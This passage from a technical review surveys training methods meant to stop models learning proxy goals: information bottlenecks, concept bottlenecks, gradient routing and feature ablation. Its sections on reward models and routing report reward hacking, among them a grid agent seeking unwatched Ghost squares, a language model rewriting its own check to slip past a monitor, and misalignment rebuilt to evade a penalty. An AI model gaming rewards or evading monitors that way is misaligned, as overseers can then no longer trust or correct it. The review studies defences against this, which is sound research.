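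A depth limit would mainly restrict long hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite complexity theory results suggesting that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems. A model with limited depth would then have to write down part of any sufficiently long plan. But a limit near the largest Gemma 3 model's bound would leave ample room for the ten or so steps in which Carlsmith's imagined network decides to be deceptive. The limit would also apply equally whether a model had the intended objective or a proxy.

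## Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck limits how much information about the input one part of a network can pass to the next. Researchers hope that the network will then discard spurious details and keep what the task requires.

### Counting bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places. A note of its exact place carries 3 bits about it, a note of whether it is in the left or right half carries 1 bit, and an unrelated note carries none. In general, the mutual information I(X;Z) is the average of

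log₂ [p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z))]

which compares how often x and z occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For the note about halves, the ratio is always (1/8) / (1/8 × 1/2) = 2, which gives 1 bit.

An information bottleneck puts a representation Z between the network's input X and its target Y, such as the correct label. Training then maximizes I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). The first term measures how much information Z carries about the target, and the second subtracts β for every bit Z carries about the input. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed this objective in 2000.

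Mutual information is hard to compute for inputs such as images, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version of the bottleneck that networks can learn by gradient descent. The first part of the network, the encoder, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in Z. The network draws the number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and its later layers receive only the result. The loss is the prediction error plus β times a KL term, which measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal one (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For a single number, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

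If the encoder always outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the KL term is zero and the later layers receive pure noise. To pass on a yes or no, the encoder could output a mean of 1 for yes and −1 for no, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The later layers can then read the answer from the sign of the sampled number with almost no errors. The KL term is about 1.7 bits, although the number carries only about 1 bit of information. On average, the KL term is never smaller than the mutual information, so penalizing it limits how much information gets through.

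Unlike an L2 penalty, mutual information doesn't change when an engineer rescales the inputs.

### Why a bottleneck can favor running right

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent gains nothing by passing its location through the bottleneck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin is visible in 10% of frames, in one of eight equally likely places on the screen. An agent that heads for the coin must pass on an average of 0.77 bits per frame about it, 0.47 for whether it is visible and 0.3 for where it is. An agent that runs right needs none of these bits. If the two agents earn the same reward and otherwise need the same information, a bottleneck penalty of β = 0.1 per bit makes the average loss per frame 0.077 lower for the proxy, running right.

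This advantage disappears if the encoder chooses the direction before the bottleneck. Both agents then pass on only "go right", which takes the same number of bits whether or not the encoder used the coin to choose it. The bottleneck therefore favors either the proxy or neither objective, depending on where the designers put it.

A few displaced coins in the training data might not change this. Suppose the coin is visibly out of place in 1% of frames, again in one of eight places, and noticing it lowers the loss on those frames by 2 units. The average saving is 0.02 per frame, and getting it requires passing on an average of 0.11 bits per frame. If β is above about 0.18, ignoring the coin still gives a lower total of loss and penalty. More levels with the same share of displaced coins would not help, because both the saving and the penalty apply to every frame. A description-length penalty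 applies only once to the whole network, so enough data can outweigh it.

A bottleneck helps when the spurious detail takes more bits than the real cue. An agent trained on 500 levels could memorize a route through each one. To follow the right route, it would have to pass its later layers about 9 bits identifying the level, plus its position. An agent that reacts to obstacles might need only a few bits about what lies just ahead. The bottleneck therefore favors reacting to obstacles, which also works in new levels.

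### Bottlenecks in reinforcement learning

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) first tested this idea on artificial data. Each item contained two codes for its class, but only one also worked in the test data. The misleading code could represent each class in several ways. Every network fit the training data perfectly, so its test performance showed which code it relied on. Networks with a bottleneck relied on the general code more than networks with other regularizers did, especially when data were scarce or the misleading code had few variants.

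Noise causes extra trouble in reinforcement learning because an agent collects its own training data. Noise can cause the agent to make a mistake that ends an episode before it reaches the reward. It also makes the critic's estimates less reliable. Igl and colleagues therefore developed selective noise injection, which turns the noise off while the agent collects data and when the critic estimates future reward. The method computes each update to the agent's behavior as a mixture of one update with noise and one without.

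In one experiment, an agent had to pass through up to three rooms to reach a green square, with a new random layout in every episode. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. Agents with the other regularizers solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones.

Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the agents were trained with weight decay and distorted images. Adding dropout or batch normalization, two other common regularizers, made them perform worse, while adding the bottleneck with selective noise made them perform clearly better. Using only noise-free updates, which turns the bottleneck into an L2 penalty on the network's internal values, worked less well than mixing noisy and noise-free updates, so the noise itself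 seems to have helped. However, each result came from only three random seeds.

This experiment measured how well agents handled new levels but did not test which goal they pursued. An agent that ran right could have scored the same as one that sought the coin, because the coin was in its usual place. A bottleneck could improve that score by helping the agent run right more skillfully.

Later work has the same limitation. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) raised β gradually during training, so that agents could learn the task before they had to compress their inputs. An agent that balanced a pole on a cart then coped with physical parameters more than 10 times larger than those in training, but its goal stayed the same. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change, but consider it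 a reasonable bet because most environments keep the same underlying rules, such as the laws of physics. Shared rules give no reason to expect an agent to choose the coin over the right end when the coin is somewhere else.

### Bottlenecks in reward models

Bottlenecks relate more directly to objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a trained network. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores. If people often prefer longer answers because they contain more detail, the reward model may learn to reward length. The language model can then hack the reward by padding its answers.

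*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts a variational bottleneck inside the reward model. A language model with an extra output layer produces a mean and standard deviation for each number in a short list, and a small network turns a random draw from these distributions into a score. The training loss adds a KL term for each response to the usual comparison of the two. In tuning experiments, a list of 128 numbers and a β of 0.1 gave the best results.

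The first InfoRM experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the "true" reward. One version also reversed 25% of the larger model's judgments to imitate disagreement among people. Late in training, an ordinary reward model kept giving the language model higher rewards while the true reward fell, whereas both rewards kept rising with InfoRM.

Experiments with human preference data and a 7-billion-parameter model used GPT-4 to compare responses. On requests for help, GPT-4 rated the response from the model trained with InfoRM as better in 54.5% of comparisons, and the response from the model trained with an ordinary reward model as better in 12.0%. When the ordinary method also used a KL penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%. The model trained with InfoRM also gave shorter answers and refused fewer harmless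 requests.

A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), reports less favorable results for InfoRM on its own. It uses the same measures in a setting with a low risk of reward hacking, where training used twice as many prompts about helpfulness as about harmlessness, instead of the equal numbers in the main experiments. On helpfulness, InfoRM still easily beat the ordinary method with a KL penalty, but on harmlessness its advantage was small or absent.

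The researchers therefore added a second penalty. They had noticed that responses GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were usually outliers in the bottleneck's representation, far from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The new penalty is proportional to this distance, measured relative to the usual spread in each direction, so the same shift counts twice as much where the standard deviation is half as large. The table shows the percentage of harmlessness comparisons that each version won and lost against the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

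| Language model | InfoRM alone: won / lost | With the outlier penalty: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

The bottleneck did little harm to the reward models' accuracy. On data similar to the training data, the Qwen2.5 reward model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 74.4% on helpfulness and from 73.6% to 73.2% on harmlessness. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, it rose by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The main drawbacks are that the strength of the compression has to be tuned and that the outlier penalty keeps responses somewhat similar to the starting model's. It is unclear whether the results hold for models much larger than 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 both judged the responses and identified the reward hacking, so any blind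 spots it has would affect both measures.

### Whether compression removes the length bias

Shorter answers suggest that InfoRM relied less on length, but the bottleneck objective doesn't guarantee this. Length does predict people's choices in the training data, and a reward model needs only 1 bit to record which response is longer. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of the time, which makes this bit worth 0.066 bits of information about the choice. A judgment of quality that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.189 bits. If the two make errors independently, they are worth 0.238 bits together. When a reward model can only keep or drop each cue as a whole, the bottleneck gives these results:

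| Price per bit (β) | If quality takes 4 bits | If quality takes 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Keeps both | Keeps both |
| 0.06 | Keeps only length | Keeps only quality |
| 0.10 | Keeps neither | Keeps only quality |

The bottleneck keeps quality and drops length across a wide range of penalty weights when the encoder can condense quality into a single verdict, but not at any penalty weight when quality takes 4 bits. A language model that already represents quality compactly might therefore benefit from a bottleneck. This could explain InfoRM's results, though the experiments didn't test that explanation.

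In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to InfoRM, that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias the objective does not specify. Their method, DIR, penalizes only the mutual information between the reward model's prediction and a bias that the designers name, such as which response is longer. A small extra network learns to predict the bias from the reward model's internal state, and the reward model learns to make those predictions uninformative. They report that DIR reduced biases toward length, formatting and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and improved the language models' performance on a range of benchmarks.

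DIR, like the penalty on the right end's weight in the two-weight model, requires designers to know the shortcut in advance. It could also remove something they want. If the better answer really is the longer one 60% of the time, even a perfect reward model's verdicts share 0.03 bits of information with length, and DIR's penalty would push the model away from those correct verdicts. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to avoid having to name the bias. They assume that separate hidden factors, some spurious and some not, produce the text. Under their assumptions, they prove that a method can recover the non-spurious factors without measuring the spurious ones.

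### Adding invariance across environments

Another way to identify a shortcut is to train in several environments and look for features whose relation to the right answer is the same in all of them. However, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that requiring this consistency is not enough for some classification tasks, including ones where the reliable features determine the answer.

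Suppose a reliable feature r always equals the label, which is +1 or −1, while a shortcut s equals the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. A classifier that uses the sign of 2r + s is right every time in both environments, because 2r always outweighs s, so an invariance requirement would not rule it out. But if the shortcut later became five times as strong and had the wrong sign, an example labeled +1 would score 2 − 5 = −3 and be misclassified.

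A bottleneck can break this tie. If the representation must be a weighted sum of the features, 2r + s takes four values and carries about 1.61 bits when the environments are equally common. The reliable feature alone is just as accurate but carries only 1 bit, so the bottleneck removes the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining a form of this constraint with invariance fixes important failures of invariance alone, provided the environments don't change too much.

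The combination still needs environments where the shortcut sometimes fails. If the coin were at the far right in every environment, running right would be as invariant as seeking the coin, and the bottleneck could favor running right because it takes fewer bits.

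## Architectures that restrict what a model can represent or pass on

A penalty discourages a solution, but training can still select it if it improves reward or accuracy enough. A structural limit either removes the solution or confines it to a known part of the network. In the two-weight model of CoinRun, deleting the input for the right end leaves w₁ = 1 as the only solution that fits. The designer has no penalty strength to tune, and the agent cannot relearn the proxy however much it trains. But it also cannot learn to use the right end for anything else it might need. A cap on depth rules out long hidden computations in the same way.

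### Decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model translates its input into concepts that people have named, such as an object's position, and computes its output only from those concepts. Unlike an information bottleneck, which limits the amount of information that passes through, a concept bottleneck determines what that information is about.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, and fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these values. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, which a person can read as a series of yes-or-no tests.

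The tree for Pong revealed that the agent largely ignored the ball, which nobody had noticed. A Pong player has to move a paddle to meet the ball, but the agent chose its moves mainly by the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the two had a correlation of 99.6%. When the opponent was invisible but still playing, the agent's score fell to about the level of random play. An ordinary deep network failed in the same way. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, had not exposed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles.

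Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment. It looks more like reliance on a shortcut than goal misgeneralization, because the agent lost its skill when the opponent disappeared and did not competently pursue another goal.

To correct the agent, they deleted the opponent from its list of objects before training. The corrected agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game they scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected agents, 16.4 for the deep network and 14.6 for a human player. The differences between the three kinds of agent are within the usual variation between runs, so the correction did not measurably reduce the agents' ability to play Pong.

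Deleting a shortcut can make an agent much less accurate when the shortcut is more reliable than the intended feature. The ball flickers on the screen, which may be why the agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent estimates the ball's height from two readings with independent errors. The error variance is 4 for the reading from the ball and 1 for the reading from the paddle. The best weighted average puts 0.2 on the ball and 0.8 on the paddle, for a variance of 0.8. Without the paddle, the variance is 4. More data from the same game would not stop agents from relying on the paddle, because it improves their estimates in that game.

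In Boxing, the researchers pruned several concepts they considered unimportant, including the objects' previous positions. The pruned agents scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the unpruned ones. Without pruning or other guidance, the concept agents matched or beat the deep network in eight of the nine games and came close in the ninth. They had an advantage, though, because they received almost perfect object positions from the game's memory.

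The designers had to supply a sufficient list of concepts and recognize a bad reason when they saw one in the tree, but they didn't have to suspect the opponent's paddle in advance, as penalizing its use would have required. CoinRun would be harder to correct this way. Seeking the coin requires all the information that running right does, so removing a concept could not rule out this proxy without also ruling out the intended goal.

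### Missing concepts and leaks

A list of objects leaves out other parts of a scene, such as the maze in the game MsPacman. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to expand their concepts to cover it. Some designers fill such gaps by adding a bypass that carries unnamed information from the input to the output. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes these bypasses as a direct route for information about the task, so a model could also use them for a shortcut.

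A neural network can also reconstruct a concept that the designers removed. When Delfosse and colleagues took away the computed relations, agents that still used a neural network to choose actions did noticeably worse in only one game, while agents that used a decision tree did worse in six. A neural network could calculate the distance between the paddles from their positions, so deleting only that distance would achieve little, whereas deleting the opponent itself avoided this problem.

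Information can also leak through the permitted concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classified whether a person in a picture was male and encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for the concept "young". A model could do this by scoring young people 0.93 when the team name is present and 0.91 when it is absent. Both scores correctly indicate "young", but the second decimal place passes information about the team to the rest of the network. Leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance.

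Rounding every score to yes or no would erase that decimal place, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) found that leakage still occurs with yes-or-no concepts, though it is weaker. Low measured leakage does not prove that the bottleneck works. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more flexible designs scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. The comparison used one random seed. The Atari agents leave less room for leakage because reward trains only the part that chooses actions, so it cannot train the object detector to encode extra information.

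### Sending unwanted learning to a removable part

Gradient routing lets a network learn unwanted behavior in a part that designers can later delete. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network. For language models, they add neurons, route the learning from unwanted data into them, and delete them after training.

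Routing has an advantage over discarding unwanted examples when designers can identify only some of them. Suppose that a behavior's strength is a + b, where a is a weight in the part of the network that designers will keep and b is a weight in the part they will delete. Training raises the sum from 0 to 1. Half of the relevant examples are labeled and update only b, while the unlabeled half update both weights equally. On average b grows twice as fast as a, so training stops at a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, and deleting b leaves a third of the behavior. If the designers had discarded the labeled half and trained a alone on the rest, a would have reached 1. With 90% of the examples labeled, routing would leave about 9% of the behavior, but discarding would still leave all of it. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The removable part already handles the unlabeled examples, so the rest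 of the network has less to learn from them.

One test of routing gave an agent a choice between two goals. The agent moved around a small grid containing a Diamond square, which the designers wanted it to reach, and a Ghost square, which they did not. The designers could tell which kind of square the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. One group of agents lost a point for reaching a Ghost under oversight and gained a point for reaching any other target. These agents learned to avoid Ghosts that were under oversight and to seek out nearby ones that weren't.

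The routed agents had two subnetworks and a gate that mixed their outputs. When an agent reached a square under oversight, only the subnetwork assigned to that kind of square learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select it. Other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the Diamond subnetwork. With 5% of squares under oversight, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. However, the setting was very simple, and the method requires that the network still behave coherently after part of it is removed.

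Later experiments measured how much unwanted learning ends up outside the parts of a model meant to contain it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to a few removable parts. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted those parts, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

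They also removed biology from a larger model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its former level, as many as a model trained without biology or related subjects. When a conventional method suppressed the knowledge after training instead, only 13 million tokens were needed to restore it. Removing biology this way reduced the larger model's capabilities about as much as training it with 5% less compute.

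Deleting the removable part can harm the model much more when that part has taken on general skills. After Cloud and colleagues deleted the part of a 700-million-parameter model meant to hold knowledge of viruses, the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 1.94. Brief further training repaired nearly all of this damage. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for specialized modules. Updating the shared part of the network more often on specialist data makes the model more competent in the specialty but makes the modules less separate.

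### Routing with an unreliable monitor

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing against reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into an expression with a required value. The model also had to return the test that checked its answer, and earned full reward if the answer passed. It could therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or substituting an easier problem. A monitor caught every test that always passes but no other kind of cheating.

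When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped it but deleted the rule in about 26% of its responses, which the monitor would not have flagged. With routing, the monitor did not affect the reward. Flagged responses updated only a removable module, while the others updated both that module and a permanent one. The model cheated in up to 38% of responses during training, but almost never did after the researchers deleted the removable module. On versions of the task where cheating was impossible, its success rate was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training. An otherwise similar model trained without routing still cheated in about 22% of responses after the same deletion.

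Absorption may not be the main reason for this success. The model was already earning full reward through the cheating that the monitor could catch, so it had little to gain from discovering other kinds, and they never emerged. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. They also note that routing fails when what the removable module learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. In the toy model, the unlabeled examples would then train *a* on their own.

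Routing can also leave too little skill in the permanent module. If a model learns to cheat in every response, it has no honest responses to learn from, and the removable module may learn part of the task from any honest responses that do occur. The researchers therefore trained the permanent module by itself on some of the data. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments and below the untrained model's in another.

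Designers need to recognize some examples of the unwanted behavior, but they don't need to know where in the network it would naturally arise. CoinRun's training levels contain no such examples, and adding levels with a displaced coin would correct the goal without any routing.

### Removing internal directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept from a trained model's internal activity while the model learns a new task. The model then has to learn the task another way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) explains the procedure. Designers first fine-tune the model normally and compare its internal activity before and after. They break the difference down into directions, and a person or another model reads the texts that most strongly activate each direction and picks out the unwanted ones. They then fine-tune the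 original model again. At chosen layers, they replace the internal state h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted concept. Preventive steering does the reverse, since, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes, it adds the unwanted direction during training.

The projection leaves a wanted feature intact only if it is perpendicular to everything removed. Suppose the unwanted direction is (0.8, 0.6) and a feature the task needs is (0, 1). Their overlap is 0.6, so the projection subtracts 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which has 80% of the original length and points in a different direction. Choosing the wrong direction to remove would do more damage, and this is a risk because fine-tuning changes wanted and unwanted traits together, so some of the largest differences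 may represent the task itself.

A related method, BLOCK-EM (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), applies such an intervention to emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, after which 40% of its responses to unrelated prompts were misaligned, compared with none before. By comparing the two models, they selected 20 internal features that could cause misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when reversed in the fine-tuned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Unlike a projection, this penalty does not remove the features' original activity.

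Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the model learned to give bad advice in other fields or to write insecure code. At one penalty strength, misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six tasks. The model's success at the intended task, which was the narrow bad behavior itself, fell by about 4%, and the share of incoherent responses rose by 2.7 percentage points. In the finance experiments, the strongest penalty cut misalignment to 2.8% but made 12% of responses incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the penalized one largely prevented this incoherence.

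These results came from a single pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so the model did not need to change those layers to get around the penalty. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the internal state at the penalized layer with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared. They also found new features at that layer that could control misalignment. Training had apparently rebuilt the unwanted computation in directions that the penalty did not cover. Penalizing the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. Using a projection onto the same 20 features instead of the penalty would not by itself have prevented this, because the other directions would still have been free.

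## Training toward human-like representations

Removing a feature or an internal direction works only if designers can identify it. Another approach leaves the network free to use any feature but changes which features are easiest to learn from. Its premise is that a network that groups things as people do will learn the intended goal more easily than a proxy built from features no person would choose. Networks do seem to rely on such features. For example, many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents apparently found a yellow line by the green component of its color.

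The two-weight model of CoinRun shows how a representation could influence the learned goal. The right end's input was twice the coin's, so the trained model relied mostly on the right end. Suppose designers retrain the visual part of the network to make the coin stand out more, raising its input from 1 to 4. Gradient descent from zero then ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.1. The model now predicts 0.8 for a coin elsewhere and 0.2 for a right end without a coin. These predictions are the reverse of the original model's, although the training levels and rewards are the same.

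But people notice the end of a level too. If the retraining multiplied both inputs by 4, the original predictions would not change. The premise applies only to proxies that are alien to people, so it does not apply to running to the right.

### Perception, concepts and values

A network has human-like perception if it relies on the parts of an image that people rely on. It has human-like concepts if it groups things as people do, such as by grouping a lizard with a dog rather than with a fern. It would have human-like values if it preferred the outcomes that people prefer. A network could have human-like perception and concepts without having human-like values.

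Even measures of perception and concepts can disagree. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 image networks and found that the most accurate ones relied on parts of the image less like those people use. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger regularization all reduced agreement with human perception. By contrast, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured networks' similarity judgments and found that larger networks tended to agree more with people, learn better from a few examples, or both. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures attention, broad similarity and fine similarity separately because they capture different properties.

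### Matching similarity judgments

Researchers often study concepts with an odd-one-out test, in which people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least with the others. A network represents each picture as a list of numbers, so its choice depends on which two lists are most similar. If the similarities are S₁₂, S₁₃ and S₂₃, a common formula for the probability that the network pairs the first two pictures is

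exp(S₁₂) / (exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃))

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the pair people chose.

Suppose a network describes pictures by two numbers, one for leafy texture and one for being an animal. A lizard is (2, 1), a fern (2, 0) and a dog (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 4 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for fern and dog. People would pair the lizard with the dog, but the network has a 5% chance of doing so, which gives a penalty of 3.07. If training makes texture count a quarter as much and being an animal four times as much, the similarity becomes 1 for lizard and fern and 4 for lizard and dog. The chance rises to 94% and the penalty falls to 0.07. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes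 an early method that similarly kept a trained network's features and learned only how much each should count.

This kind of change can damage distinctions that the test does not cover. In the example, the network now gives texture little weight, though it may need texture to tell a fern from ivy. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem with 4.7 million human responses about 1,854 objects. When the researchers adjusted a network's representation only to match these responses, 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbor, and the network did worse at new tasks. Adding a penalty for changing which images were close together preserved the nearest neighbor for 76.3% of images and reduced agreement with people only slightly. The network also became better than the original at learning new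 categories from a few examples and at spotting unusual images.

A later method, AligNet, retrains whole networks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, first adjusted a "teacher" network to match human judgments and had it label many new triplets of images. They then trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. One network had represented lizards much like plants and fruits of similar texture or color, but after this training it placed them near other animals. On triplets from broadly different categories, the networks' agreement with the majority human answer rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Guessing gives 33%, and individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time.

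Retraining also made the networks more robust. Accuracy on photographs that image networks usually misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy with one example per category improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. These tests did not measure which of two features the networks rely on when both predicted the label equally well in training. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their models ignore context. A coin resembles a button in shape and a banknote in use, and the goal determines which resemblance matters.

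### Networks that agree with people only moderately

A partial increase in agreement with people may do harm. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a person teaching a network about a new object through comparisons, such as whether it is more like a cat or a fox. If the network disagrees with the person on a fraction ε of comparisons, each answer carries 1 − H(ε) useful bits, where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

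When ε is 0.1, each answer carries 0.53 bits, so the network needs about 1.9 times as many comparisons as one that agrees perfectly. When ε is 0.25, it needs 5.3 times as many, and when ε is 0.5, the answers are useless. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because the network can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts that networks with ε near 0.5 will learn worst.

The researchers tested this on 491 image networks, using over 425,000 human similarity judgments. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five networks: those that agreed most with people, those closest to the average and those that agreed least, by one of the researchers' three measures of agreement.

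| Test images | Most agreement | Average agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The study compared existing networks, so it does not show that a network would pass through the dip if designers trained it to be more human-like. The theory may not explain the right-hand column either. The BEiT networks had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples, possibly because of how their developers trained them. Agreement accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from one example per category, and it mattered less for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures people had judged. Still, Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that designers who cannot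 collect enough human data to reach high agreement might get better results by not trying to make their networks human-like.

### Matching attention and brain activity

Fel and colleagues trained networks to use the same parts of an image as people do. Their data came from a game in which players marked the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognize the object. Players tended to mark the faces of animals and the working parts of tools. The training method maps how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel and penalizes differences between this map and the players' markings.

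In the two-weight model, the network's sensitivity to the coin is w₁ and its sensitivity to the right end is w₂. If people marked only the coin, matching their map would push w₂ toward zero, just as the penalty on w₂ alone did. The designers would not have to find the shortcut. But this works only because the people who marked the coin already knew it was the goal, so their map adds information about the intended objective that the training levels lack.

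A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement with human maps, where 100% is the agreement between groups of people. Its accuracy improved by 4%, while another network's barely changed. The method also made networks more human-like on a test it had not trained them for, which measured how much of an animal had to be visible before they recognized it. However, low scores on the main measure mean little, because an average map that was the same for every picture and mostly marked the center matched human maps at least as well as half of the 84 ordinary networks did.

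Designers could instead penalize a network when its internal activity differs from brain recordings, or build its early layers to imitate visual cortex. Fel and colleagues report that recent large networks explain brain recordings worse than older, less accurate ones. They warn that biological constraints tend to reduce accuracy and must be developed separately for each architecture. Behavioral data may achieve the same end indirectly, since *Beginning with You* (2025) describes a model that came closer to human neural responses after training on human similarity judgments. Visual cortex is probably a poor source of information about goals, though, because a player who wants the coin and one who wants to reach the wall see the same level.

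### Giving a network a head start

Meta-learning trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths used it to transfer a preference for simple rules from a Bayesian model to a neural network. The Bayesian model gives higher prior probability to artificial languages with shorter definitions. In each of 25,000 rounds, they drew a language from this prior, trained a copy of a recurrent network on it, and adjusted the original network's starting weights to improve the copy's predictions on new strings. The resulting network learned formal patterns from a few examples. It also learned some aspects of English syntax better than a standard network.

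*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that this procedure gives the network a good starting point rather than a prior. A prior would influence the result throughout training, but here later training minimizes the ordinary loss. The original procedure also stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for longer, its predictions on new strings got worse, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

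They also tested whether the network had learned the rule for strings of a's followed by equally many b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 of each letter, it predicted the end of the string correctly for up to 38 of each. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian model that McCoy and Griffiths used for comparison had learned the exact rule, which works at any length. The original evaluation did not show this difference because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings.

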